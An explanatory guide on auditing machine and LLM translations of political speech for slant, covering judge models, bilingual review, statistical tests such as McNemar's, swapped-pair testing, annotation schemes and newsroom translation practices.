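Metzger got much better results with newer judges. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3,000 of the Pali translations from 0 to 100, seeing only the source and the translation. The 10% with the worst scores contained 81.6% of the major errors. However, the same three models had decided which errors were major, using a human translation for reference, so the figure partly measures their consistency. Their scores were still the best signal when Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations personally. Judges no stronger than the translating models did clearly worse, so it makes sense to use the strongest available model as the judge.

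It is better to ask the judge specific questions, such as whether any accusation is weaker in English, than to ask only for a score. A reader who sees a score of 92 can't tell whether the translation lost eight points for a misplaced comma or for mistranslating "murdered".

### Step 8: Send the doubtful passages to a bilingual reader

By now, the reader of the invented speech has doubts about the first two sentences and about the threat in the fourth, which the translator should have marked. The reader has no doubts about the third sentence.

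| Check | "Murdered" became "killed" | Clause about the order dropped | "Disappeared" became "missing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term list | Caught | Missed | Missed, because the term wasn't listed |
| Word count by sentence | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Second system | Caught, because it chose differently | Caught | Missed, because it chose the same word |
| Questions | Caught by a question about the accusation | Caught | Missed |
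| Back-translation | Depends on the word that comes back | Probably caught | Missed |

The bilingual reader should also get a few passages that nothing has flagged, because Metzger found major errors in 1.8% of the translations that an initial automatic ranking had placed in the safest fifth. For a short speech, it may be simplest to send the whole text.

Narrow questions save the bilingual reader's time. For example, the reader could be asked whether *asesinó* accuses the police of a crime, what *desaparecidos* suggests in this country, and whether the audience would hear the last sentence as a threat. It is better not to tell the reader which answer the checks point to. If a lot depends on the text, two readers with different politics are better than one, since people who know a conflict well often favor one side.

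Developers who check translations on a large scale also keep bilingual assessment. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) combines a quality score, a comparison of meaning, back-translation by an independent system and a judge from a different family of models. It uses these checks to find systematic failures and choose what to review, and states that they do not replace bilingual assessment.

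### If there is no bilingual reader

If no one who reads the language is available, a dictionary is the best way to check single words, since it doesn't choose the likeliest wording for the sentence as a language model does. A Spanish dictionary will distinguish *asesinar* from *matar*, and its examples may show the political sense of *desaparecido*. Someone who reads a related language can also help. A Portuguese speaker would recognise most of the example, though similar words can be stronger in one language than in the other.

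A human translation by a news agency, an embassy or the speaker's party is also worth looking for. Each may be slanted, but a party translating for foreigners and a government quoting its enemy have opposite reasons to change the wording. If both write "murdered", their agreement is better evidence for that word than agreement between two language models.

If a word's meaning is still in doubt, the translation should quote the original word and give its possible meanings, as in "the police killed (*asesinó*, which can mean 'murdered') eleven demonstrators". A summary can rely on what every version supports, such as the date and the number of dead, and say that a machine translated the rest. Whether *iremos a buscarlo* is a threat depends on the speaker, the crowd and what happened the last time someone said it. A decision that depends on that sentence should wait until someone who knows the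 language has read it, even if that means paying a translator for ten minutes' work.

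## Testing a translation system for slant

Checking the translation of one speech can reveal a softened accusation, but it can't show whether the system would have softened the same accusation from the other side. That requires an audit, in which people translate many texts from both sides with the system and count what changes. An audit of one language pair needs roughly a thousand short statements, a few bilingual readers and some simple statistics.

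### Choosing the texts

The test set should include the same number of texts from each political side, on the same topics. If the government's texts are all about the budget and the opposition's are all about police violence, a system that tones down violence will seem biased against the opposition. The labelled European Parliament debates from *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* are a convenient source, but testers should still pair the texts by hand, for example a Green statement on fishing quotas with a Conservative one. They should also add some recent texts that models are unlikely to have seen in training.

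The texts should also be about equally hard to translate, so that the test shows whether the system treats similar statements differently. Length is easy to match, but predictability matters too, since Lerner and Yvon found that parties whose texts a model predicts poorly tend to get worse translations. However, if a model has trouble with a party's language because its training data contained little of it, an audit that uses only the party's easy sentences will hide a real disadvantage. It is therefore worth also testing a random, unmatched sample to measure the quality of the translations readers get.

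Every test text should have been originally written in the language the system translates from. Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, found that translated text differs from original text in ways that can distort test results, and recommended leaving source texts that are themselves translations out of test sets. In a political audit, an earlier translator may also have already softened the insults.

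The audit should cover both translation directions and analyse them separately, because opposite slants, like ChatGPT-4's between Hebrew and English, can cancel out in a combined total.

### Counting the changes

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 Spanish statements about a carbon tax, 500 for it and 500 against, and has a system translate them into English. Bilingual readers or a program then label the stance of each statement before and after translation.

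| | For the tax in English | Against it in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the tax in Spanish | 452 | 48 | 500 |
| Against it in Spanish | 22 | 478 | 500 |
| Total | 474 | 526 | 1,000 |

Seventy statements (7%) changed stance. The other 930 contain no information about a lean, so McNemar's test ignores them. If b statements moved one way and c the other, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (48 − 22)² / (48 + 22) = 676 / 70 ≈ 9.7

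If the system had no slant, each of the 70 changes would be equally likely to shift a statement for or against the tax. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 in only 5% of audits and reach 9.7 in about one in 500. So the system almost certainly shifts these statements against the tax more often than in favour of it.

If 35 statements had changed in each direction, the statistic would be (35 − 35)² / 70 = 0. Still, 7% of statements would have the wrong stance, but the changes would be noise rather than slant. An audit should therefore report both the total rate of change and how far the changes lean to one side.

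The usual formula for McNemar's test is unreliable when few statements change. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses the test to compare two classifiers and switches to exact probabilities when there are fewer than 20 changes. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the standard exact version is too cautious and that a variant called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, works well. With nine changes one way and two the other, the exact p-value is 0.065 and the mid-p value is 0.039. An auditor should choose the version in advance, since in this example only the mid-p result is significant at the 0.05 level.

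Small audits also often miss real slant. With 200 statements and the same 7% rate of change, there would be about 14 changes, and the mid-p test would detect a lean as strong as the one in the example only about a third of the time. A finding of "no significant slant" from an audit that size is therefore very weak evidence that the system is neutral.

McNemar's test can also wrongly indicate slant if the texts are unbalanced. Suppose 800 statements favour the tax and 200 oppose it, and the system reverses 5% of each. That makes 40 changes against the tax and 10 in favour, and the statistic is 18. The translations as a whole are less favourable to the tax than the originals, but the system has treated both sides alike. With 500 statements on each side, the same system would produce about 25 changes each way.

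### Why the two-proportion test misses the lean

The two-proportion test, which Shafiabadi and Yvon used alongside McNemar's, compares the favourable share before translation (500 of 1,000) with the share afterwards (474 of 1,000). The average of the two shares is 0.487, so

z = (0.500 − 0.474) / √(0.487 × 0.513 × 2/1,000) ≈ 1.2

Significance at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.96, so the two-proportion test shows no significant lean in data where McNemar's test shows a clear one.

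The formula assumes two unrelated samples, such as 1,000 statements from one newspaper and 1,000 from another. There, a gap of 26 could easily come from which statements happened to fall in each sample. The audit uses the same statements in both samples, so this kind of chance difference can't occur, but the formula still allows for it.

The test works if the auditor compares separate groups. The system reversed 48 of the 500 statements for the tax (9.6%) and 22 of the 500 against it (4.4%). Comparing those two shares gives a z of about 3.2. This comparison is also better when the two sides have different numbers of statements, because it tests whether the system reverses one side's statements at a higher rate.

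Both tests assume that the statements are independent. Fifty sentences from one sarcastic speaker provide far less evidence than fifty independent ones. The simplest solution is to take one statement from each speech and only a few from any one speaker.

### Stance on a longer scale

Labelling texts only as "for" or "against" misses most softening, such as a change from "robbery" to "a mistake". *Stance Drift* (2026), which studies how stance changes when AI writes and interprets people's messages, uses five positions. The results go into a five-by-five table, with the original stance in the rows and the stance afterwards in the columns. Texts on the diagonal kept their stance, and the stance preservation rate is the average of the five diagonal shares.

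The cells off the diagonal matter more in a translation audit. The auditor can count how many statements moved towards the tax and how many moved away from it, then compare the two counts with McNemar's formula. A separate count of statements that moved towards the middle would measure softening. If a system softens strong statements on both sides equally, the softening count will be high, but the McNemar comparison will show no lean.

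### When nothing turns up

If bilingual readers check 300 randomly chosen sentences and find no shift, the true rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of finding nothing in 300 sentences would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the readers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after n checks with no findings is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 sentences with no findings.

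The rule comes from medicine, where people use it to judge claims that a drug has no side effects. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking first how thoroughly researchers looked for them. If the bilingual readers notice only half of all shifts, finding none in 300 sentences puts the upper limit on the rate at about 2%, not 1%. The limit also applies only to the kind of text they sampled, so a result from sentences about fishing quotas is almost no evidence of how the system translates speeches on a massacre.

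### Swapped pairs

However carefully an auditor matches real texts, the two sides will still use different words. Swapped pairs avoid the problem by using the same sentence twice with only the party or nation exchanged:

> The Labour minister lied to parliament about the hospital figures.
>
> The Conservative minister lied to parliament about the hospital figures.

One test for slant uses pairs of English sentences that differ only in the party accused. If the Spanish translation has *mintió* ("lied") for Labour and *faltó a la verdad* (roughly "was not truthful") for the Conservatives, the party's name has changed the wording of the accusation. One such pair may be an accident. Suppose that in 400 pairs the system softens only the accusation against the Conservatives in 30 and only the one against Labour in 12. McNemar's statistic is then 18² / 42, or about 7.7. If the system had no slant,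 a value at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 180 audits.

Swapped pairs have a big practical advantage because the auditor can black out the party's name in the translation before grading, so the graders can't favour a side. In a real speech, hiding the name usually isn't enough, because the rest of the text reveals the speaker.

Most assistants choose words partly at random, so the auditor should also translate some sentences twice without changing them. If the wording of the accusation differs in 8% of these repeated translations, a similar rate in pairs where the name was swapped is no evidence that the name affects the translation.

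*Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (2019) tested Google Translate's English-to-Chinese translations by changing single words in the English sentences. It found cases where the change led to unequal translations, which it called fairness bugs.

Some swaps produce sentences that make no sense. A model might "correct" the sentence "Sinn Féin demands closer union with Britain", and the correction would reflect knowledge of Irish politics rather than a preference. Invented events that could involve either side work better. Swapped pairs also can't detect slant that comes from a party's own vocabulary, because both versions use the same words, so an audit needs real texts to find it.

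### Earlier tests of structure

Swapped pairs are a form of what software engineers call metamorphic testing. The tester checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be, without needing a correct answer to compare them with. This suits translation, where a sentence can have many correct versions. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) applied the method to sentence structure. The researchers replaced one noun or adjective in an English sentence with a similar word, translated all the versions into Chinese with Google Translate and Bing, and used a parser to compare the grammar of the results. "I live on campus with smart people" was translated correctly, but replacing "smart" with "tall" produced Chinese for "I live on campus, I am tall."

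From 200 sentences, the method found 64 faulty cases in Google Translate and 70 in Bing. About 70% of its top suggestions contained real errors.

A year later, the same team varied the context instead of the word. In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), they translated a phrase from a news sentence both alone and inside the sentence, and looked for words that appeared only when it was translated alone. Half of the 200 sentences were about politics and half about business. The method found 123 faulty translations by Google and 142 by Bing, and just under 80% of the pairs it reported contained an error.

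These tests looked for errors of any kind and didn't check whether the errors favoured anyone. Their basic idea still works for language models. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes metamorphic testing as especially useful for these models because many of their tasks lack a single right answer. For political texts, an auditor could put the phrase "the regime's police" into speeches by several parties and check whether every translation keeps "regime".

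A related test may be even better at finding softening. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes PatInv, a method based on the idea that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. An auditor could give a system the same sentence twice, once with *asesinó* ("murdered") and once with *mató* ("killed"). If both are translated as "killed", the difference in meaning has been lost. A person who can't read the target language can do the comparison, since it only checks whether the two translations are identical. But someone has to look up whether the target language has a separate word for each meaning, because identical translations are a fault only if it does.

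### Human annotators and severity grades

People still have to judge how serious a shift is, usually with one of two schemes, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) or ESA (Error Span Annotation). In MQM, trained experts mark each error, assign it to a category such as omission or grammar, and grade its severity. A common formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESA, a cheaper scheme that doesn't require experts. Annotators mark each error as major (such as a changed meaning) or minor (such as a grammar or style mistake) without categorizing it further, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. They use a special tag for missing content, since an omission leaves nothing in the translation to mark. In a test on English–German translations, ESA ranked the systems about as well as MQM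 did.

Neither scheme records whom an error helps. A slant audit can add a column for this, as in these examples based on the invented sentence about the murdered demonstrators:

| Shift in the translation | Likely grade | Side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| "Murdered" becomes "killed" | Major or minor, depending on the annotator | Government |
| "Who gave the order" is missing | Major | Government |
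| "Eleven" becomes "seventy" | Major | Opposition |
| "Must go to prison" becomes "must to go prison" | Minor | Neither |

If the annotator grades the first shift as major, the total is −16. A translation with sixteen clumsy phrases and no political fault would get the same total. Longer passages also get lower totals, because a text twice as long will have about twice as many errors. An auditor should therefore compare totals per thousand words.

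If a system translates "murdered" as "killed", annotators may well grade the change as a matter of style, so their instructions should name political softening and give examples. A finer severity scale would also help. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes the RATE scheme, which has five grades of severity instead of two.

Existing annotations are of limited use for measuring slant. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators marked 561,481 errors in the 2026 round of the WMT translation competition and graded 49.1% of them as major. They used Error Span Annotation (ESA), which records the location and severity of an error but not its type, so the data doesn't show whether an error was an omission, a softened word or a misspelling.

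Annotators also differ in strictness. In the ESA experiment, one group marked 0.45 errors per passage and another marked 1.00 in the same translations. If the stricter group graded the opposition's speeches and the other group graded the government's, the opposition's translations would seem to have about twice as many errors. Each annotator should grade equal numbers of texts from both sides, in random order.

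Even trained people often disagree about where a translation's errors are. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.36 on omissions and 0.33 on minor errors. Four language models did worse, agreeing with the humans at 0.06 to 0.30 on omissions. *Beyond Prompts* reports better results from an automatic evaluator, which matched experts at marking errors for about a twentieth of the cost. That evaluator was built for the task, while Almaghout and colleagues mostly gave models the human guidelines and allowed little or no reasoning. A well-designed evaluator could probably do a first pass, but nobody has shown that it would catch political softening. Two people with different politics should grade the passages that decide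 the result.

### A classifier that treats two languages differently

An auditor who can't afford to have people label 2,000 texts will use a program or a language model instead. If that tool labels stance more accurately in one language than in the other, it will report changes of stance that never happened.

The best control is to run human translations of the same statements through the same classifier. Suppose it labels 500 of the Spanish statements as favourable, 474 of the machine's English versions and 480 of the human ones. The count falls by 26 in the machine's versions and by 20 in the human ones, so most of the apparent loss probably comes from the classifier or from a difference between the languages. The auditor can then use McNemar's test again to compare the machine's version of each statement with the human one. Both are in English, so it no longer matters if the classifier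 treats Spanish and English differently. The European Parliament's debates already come with human translations, which saves a lot of money.

Human translations aren't a perfect standard. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined expert annotators' grades for the human reference translations in three years of WMT. Between 19% and 87% of the passages contained at least one error, depending on the language pair, and in 2024 the best machine translation beat the human one in every pair examined. Automatic scores are a poor way to find such errors. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in the references with other names of the same kind, the machine translation scored higher against the corrupted reference than against the original about a quarter of the time, even on the two most robust metrics. In a political text, the reference could name the wrong minister, so someone should at least check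 the names.

It also helps to have two human translations of each text. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political questionnaire in its official translations and then in new ones. For Qwen 2.5, the difference between the Spanish and French economic scores went from −0.31 with the official translations to +1.06 with the new ones. That study tested answers to questions, but relying on a single human translation could distort a translation audit in the same way.

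A stance classifier may itself be politically biased. *BiasFinder* (2021) tests sentiment-analysis programs by swapping details such as gender or country of origin, which shouldn't affect the result. An auditor can swap party names in the same way before using the classifier.

Random mistakes by the classifier are a separate problem. If it mislabels 3% of texts in each language, independently, then even perfect translations will seem to change stance in 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8% of cases, or 58 statements in 1,000. That is nearly as many as the 70 in the example. Balanced mistakes don't create a false lean, but they do make the total rate of change almost meaningless. Bilingual readers should therefore check all 70 flagged statements, which takes an afternoon, and a random sample of the other 930.

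Choosing the classifier after seeing the results is worse than any of these mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the error rate approached 70% for results near the significance threshold. By picking among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. An auditor should write down the model and the prompt before labelling anything, and publish that plan.

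Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels protected better against false findings than 100,000 model labels. But 100 labels are too few to detect most slant. At a 7% rate of change, 100 labeled statements would include about seven changed ones, enough to reveal only an extremely one-sided system.

### Models that judge their relatives

Language models tend to prefer text from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare one another's answers 9,312 times. An answer got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers, as they did, is important. Checking only whether Qwen preferred Qwen's answers made it look heavily biased, mostly because those answers were better.

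The size of the effect varies. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, used small judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found the preference mostly in Google's. In *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a translation system's in-house judge rated its output 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher than a separate judge did, though part of that gap could be because one judge is more lenient. In 96.4% of cases, the in-house judge's score also did not match its own list of errors, so an auditor should recalculate scores from the marked errors.

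For slant, the greater danger is that the translator and the checker share a blind spot, which was the weakness in having Claude check Claude's Polish translations. *Clash of Languages* (2026) offers a good way to avoid this. Claude translated the study's short political phrases, but the audit used no Claude model. Two unrelated systems translated the phrases back, a Qwen model judged them, and the audit included packets for human reviewers with identifying details hidden.

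Judges that compare two translations should also see them in both orders. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of pairs got a different winner when the order was reversed.

### Too many comparisons

Testing ten language pairs in both directions on five topics takes 100 tests. Even if the system has no slant, about five of them will indicate slant at the 5% significance threshold. An auditor could publish only those results, either dishonestly or through carelessness.

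The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests and misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Almaghout and colleagues used, is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m values with 0.05 × k/m. The largest value that meets its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones.

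| Direction | p-value | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| English to Hebrew | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Hebrew to English | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| English to Polish | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| Polish to English | 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

Four of these five invented results would count as significant without a correction, but only one would with a Bonferroni correction. An even better approach is to choose one main test in advance and treat the rest as leads to check on new texts.

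### Systems that change after the test

An audit describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. In 2019, He and colleagues reported translation errors, and they later noticed that some of these had disappeared after they published their data. They didn't say whether the companies had fixed those particular sentences or improved the systems generally, and outsiders usually can't tell.

An auditor should record the exact model version, the date, the prompt and the settings. That isn't always enough, because an app's operator can change its hidden instructions without changing the model. So it makes sense to keep a few hundred balanced statements private and rerun them every month or after any announced update. If the rate of change or the lean moves by more than chance would explain, a new audit is due. The private set also shows whether a developer has fixed only the published examples.

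### What to report

A useful report on the carbon tax example might say:

We tested 1,000 matched Spanish statements, half of them in favour of the tax. Bilingual readers confirmed that 7.0% changed stance when translated into English. Of these, 48 shifted against the tax and 22 in favour, a net shift of 2.6 percentage points against it (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.2).

The audit report should also give the model version and the date, list every test the auditor ran, including those that found nothing, and say how the human translations scored. It should not conclude that "the system is biased", because the result covers only one topic in one direction. It should include all 70 changed statements in full, in both languages, because critics will dispute individual labels and will sometimes be right.

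## Machine translation in newsrooms

Newsrooms are among the few places where someone can compare a translation with the original before the public relies on it. Journalists use machine translation to read foreign sources, quote foreign speakers and publish whole articles in other languages, and each use carries different risks.

### Reading, quoting and publishing

Machine translation is safest when journalists use it only for reading, because the translation isn't published. A reporter in London who wants to know whether a Turkish minister's speech contains a story needs only the gist. BBC News Labs' *Live Page Translation* describes an early trial in which journalists saw machine translations of live pages from the BBC's other language services and found them good enough to follow a story but not accurate enough to publish. Even in reading, a softened translation can make a speech look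 too dull to report, so the reporter drops it and nobody looks at the text again.

Quoting a machine translation is riskier, because readers assume that words in quotation marks are the speaker's own. A news story about a threat can depend entirely on the verb, which the model may have chosen.

An editor has far more sentences to check in a whole article, and less time for each. CNTI cites a study of AI-translated international news in Tanzania, where about 13% of the sentences had a mistranslation, an ambiguity or a missed cultural detail. In one, "street food" became "food of the road" in Kiswahili. At that rate, an article of 20 sentences would have two or three flawed ones. Most would be harmless, but an editor busy fixing clumsy phrases may not notice a fluent sentence that leaves out an accusation made in the original.

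The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed over 1,000 UK journalists between August and November 2024. A third used AI for translation at least monthly, making it the second most common use of AI after transcription (49%). The translation category covers all three uses. The figure is two years old, so it is probably higher now.

### Editions that start from a machine's draft

*Le Monde* launched its English edition in 2022 with drafts from DeepL and now uses a version of ChatGPT designed for its articles. In The Connexion's *How Le Monde in English finally broke even with AI and subscriptions*, the English edition's editor-in-chief, Elvire Camus, says that ChatGPT writes a first translation, professional translators correct it, and bilingual editors proofread the result. The team has translated about half of the newspaper's output. The financial daily *Les Echos* uses ChatGPT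 and Claude, and English-speaking journalists proofread the translations. *Le Figaro* has outsourced its English edition to a Paris company, Worldcrunch.

The BBC started a Polish service in 2025 with a team of four native speakers and a translation tool that uses DeepL. Journalists approve every article, and a line at the bottom states that AI translated it (Tobitt, *Inside the pilot BBC World Service website using AI translation*). The service uses AI to translate text but not video. In May 2026, the BBC announced similar services in Hungarian and Romanian, also with human oversight and labels (AIB, *BBC World Service to launch Hungarian and Romanian services*, 2026). In Borchardt's interview *Q&A with Peter Archer* (2025), Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, gave a translated article as an example of what the BBC will label.

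Swissinfo, Switzerland's international broadcaster, has unusually detailed written rules on AI. Its *Editorial guidelines for dealing with artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) require a person to check everything made with AI before publication, and journalists to check AI results for "possible systematic bias". In *How we use AI responsibly*, Swissinfo promises readers that its editors correct mistranslations and preserve the original meaning. It also machine-translates news agency reports, which a journalist reviews for clarity and accuracy. Swissinfo says this gives its staff time for more in-depth articles.

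The rule about systematic bias is a good one, but journalists can't follow it by checking one article at a time, because slant shows up only in a count across many articles. The labelling rule also leaves some cases unclear. Swissinfo labels translations made mainly by AI, but not the use of tools that "support adaptation from one language to another", and the editor-in-chief decides which cases need a label. The AI guidelines have no separate rule for translated quotations or for correcting an article's other language versions, so the broadcaster's general editorial rules apply to both.

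The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, allows AI translation if a journalist reviews all AI output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). When it first tried translating its stories into Spanish with AI, it had its Spanish-language staff edit the translations and promised to label them because, it said, translations "can represent a considerable change to a story" (America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*). Global Voices (2025), whose contributors write and translate its stories, is much more wary. It argues that no existing tool can reliably detect AI translations, and reserves the right to send back, reject or remove work that shows signs of dependence on AI.

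Most of these rules require a journalist to review the translation, but the review may not include a comparison with the original. A Polish journalist at the BBC can read the English original as well as the Polish draft, while an editor in London who approves an English translation from Georgian may be checking only whether the English makes sense. Live subtitles may get no review at all because there is no time for it. The NHK subtitles that gave the Senkaku Islands their Chinese name went straight to viewers.

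### News translators have always rewritten

Long before machine translation, news translators cut paragraphs, wrote new openings and explained unfamiliar names. In 1989, the scholar Karen Stetting called this mixture of translating and editing "transediting". Much of it helps readers. For example, a French reporter can write "Matignon" without explanation, but an English translator should add that it means the prime minister's office.

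The same freedom lets an editor change an article's political slant. *Modifying stance in media translation* (Milashchenko and Pavlina, 2025) compares 92 English and French articles with the Russian versions on InoSMI, a website of the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya. It describes one case in detail, an August 2022 interview in the French magazine *Causeur* with the economist Loup Viallet about President Macron's tour of Africa.

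InoSMI's editors marked some of their changes with bracketed notes, for example to say that France had "imposed" the West African franc on its former colonies. They left other changes unmarked. Viallet said that Libya collapsed in 2011, but in the Russian translation he says it collapsed "after our intrusion". The editors also dropped some questions and answers and invented the interview's last paragraph.

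An editor's note can mislead readers even when it is clearly marked. Viallet, an economist, claimed that the Central African Republic had adopted Bitcoin at Vladimir Putin's suggestion. In the Russian version, he says the country has begun to develop a national cryptocurrency, and an editor's note adds that this claim appears in the text and that no such project has been officially announced. The claim is not in the French text, but a Russian reader would conclude that Viallet had invented the project and that the editors had been careful to point this out.

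The InoSMI case shows why a published translation is a poor standard for judging a machine's faithfulness. A researcher who compared an accurate machine translation of the interview with InoSMI's version would find that the machine seemed to have omitted the last paragraph, which InoSMI had invented. Most news organisations don't invent paragraphs, however, and Milashchenko and Pavlina don't count how often each kind of change occurs.

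### Three English versions of one Japanese article

A 2025 competition run by NHK's research laboratories shows how far ordinary news translation departs from the source. In *Findings of the WAT 2025 Shared Task on Japanese–English Article-level News Translation*, Shirai, Kinugawa and colleagues (2025) took 377 articles that the Japanese agency Jiji Press had published in 2024, each paired with the agency's own English article on the same event. Translators then wrote two more English versions of each, a literal one and one that followed the conventions of English news but kept the content.

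They tested models on 100 of the articles and scored the output with BLEU, computed over whole documents. Each column of the table uses a different English version as the reference, and they changed the model's instructions to match.

| System | Literal | News style | Published article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.87 | 17.40 | 13.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.46 | 17.15 | 14.09 |
| Qwen3 8B, further trained on that kind of translation | 27.45 | 21.74 | 19.54 |

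All three systems scored lowest against the published articles, even though they were instructed to edit and to adjust the amount of information for that comparison. The published articles were only about 6% shorter than the literal translations, so cutting can't be the main reason for the low scores. Much of the difference must come from rewording and a different choice of facts.

The only team to enter the competition was also from NHK. It trained Qwen3 8B to prefer the published English articles and to avoid translations that resembled the literal or news-style versions. Its system scored 22.72 against the published articles, compared with 13.33 for GPT-4o. But in a blind comparison, human judges preferred GPT-4o in 67.5% of cases for adequacy, which usually means how much of the meaning the translation keeps. They preferred NHK's system in 5.5% and called the rest ties. They also preferred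 GPT-4o for fluency, by 48% to 13.5%.

The evidence comes from only one agency and one language pair, with two judges for each criterion. But an editor who chose a system by comparing its output with the newsroom's past translations would have picked the one the judges liked less. A newsroom that wants to test for faithfulness should commission literal translations, as Shirai and colleagues did for their first version.

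### One verb on its way through a newsroom

Suppose the president of a Spanish-speaking country says at a rally, *"Vamos a aplastar a los que pagan esta huelga"* ("We are going to crush the people paying for this strike"). A news organisation in London publishes a report of the speech in several languages.

| Stage | What happens to the verb | Who could catch the change |
|---|---|---|
| A local agency reports the speech in Spanish | *Aplastar* is in the quotation | No change yet |
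| The London desk machine-translates the report | "Crush" becomes "stop" | An editor who reads Spanish and has the report open |
| A reporter writes the English article | "Stop" appears in quotation marks | A colleague who asks for the Spanish words |
| A sub-editor writes the headline | "President vows to end strike funding" | Someone who goes back to the agency's report |
| The Polish edition translates the English article | "Stop" becomes *powstrzymać* | Nobody who compares only the Polish and the English |
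| The Spanish edition translates the English article | "Stop" becomes *detener* | Anyone who heard the speech |

The mistake is easiest to catch at the second stage, while the Spanish and the English are on the same screen. By the fourth stage, the threat to crush people has become a plan to cut off money. A careful Polish editor may still pass on the mistake, because the Polish text matches the English.

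The last stage introduces a new kind of error, because *detener* can mean "stop" but often means "arrest" when said of people. The Spanish edition would therefore quote the president as promising arrests, in the language the president actually spoke. Such misquotations can occur whenever a newsroom translates its English coverage of Latin America into Spanish. AP's in-house assistant translates from English into Spanish, according to News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*. AP's Spanish-language editors therefore need the original quotations as well as the English story.

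All this is more likely when a newsroom is in a hurry, as it would be with a story like a president's threat. When *Le Monde in English* started in 2022, it sent most machine drafts to outside translators for correction, but its own team sometimes worked directly from the machine's version if a story had to appear within an hour or two, as an employee told *The Linguist*.

### A desk procedure

A newsroom can decide how closely to check each sentence by considering how much harm a wrong word could do and whether an editor who doesn't know the source language could notice it.

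| Text | Check before publication |
|---|---|
| Direct quotation from a politician, official or armed group | A bilingual editor compares it with the recording or source text |
| Accusation, threat, denial or admission, even in paraphrase | The same |
| Article about a war or a disputed territory | A bilingual editor compares the whole text |
| Opinion article | The same, and the author sees it if possible |
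| Weather, sport or train delays | Any editor checks names and numbers against the source |

For a translated quotation, the reporter pastes the speaker's original words into the draft directly above the translation and keeps them there until publication. The bilingual editor reads the original first, so that the translation doesn't influence their reading. The translation gets quotation marks only after that editor approves the wording. If a word has no close equivalent, the reporter can paraphrase it or give the original in brackets. If the speaker originally used the language of the edition, the quotation must come from the recording and never be translated back from another language. If nobody on the staff reads the speaker's language, the checks for a single text are better than nothing, but they can't justify quotation marks around a disputed word.

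**Disputed names.** AP's *Standards around generative AI* appears alongside notes to staff on word choice, such as whether to say that Ukrainian forces "liberated" towns near Kharkiv or call the fighting in Ukraine a "war". A translation desk needs rulings like these for every language it publishes in, because the ordinary name in one may be a political statement in another. The Audiencers' *Beyond borders and between the lines* reports that Swissinfo's teams have had to create lexicons and style guides to explain Swiss institutions to foreign audiences. Disputed names could go into the same documents.

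The list should apply only to the newsroom's own sentences. If an editor gives it to the translation system as automatic replacements, the system will also change names inside quotations, and an Israeli minister who said "Judea and Samaria" will appear to have said "the West Bank".

For each translation, the desk should keep the source text or recording, the date, the name of the translation system, its unedited output and the name of the person who checked it. A link to the source isn't enough, because governments and parties edit their websites. Once the newsroom has the unedited output for a few hundred articles, someone can count the accusations that editors had to restore and check whether they came mostly from the same side.

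A label on a translated article should specify what AI did and what a person checked, so that readers can decide whether to trust a quotation. For example, "AI translated this article from Spanish, and an editor who reads Spanish checked the quotations" is more useful than "AI helped to produce this article." The label should also link to the original. Readers who stop after the headline are more likely to see the label if it is at the top of the article.

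**Corrections.** Newsrooms need to record which version each article was translated from. If a quotation in the English article says "stop" where it should say "crush", the desk can then correct that article and every edition made from it, along with the headlines, newsletters and social media posts. It also needs to notify customers who republish the article. The correction should give both the old and the new wording, because readers of the Polish edition can't tell from "we have amended a quotation" that the earlier version left out a threat.

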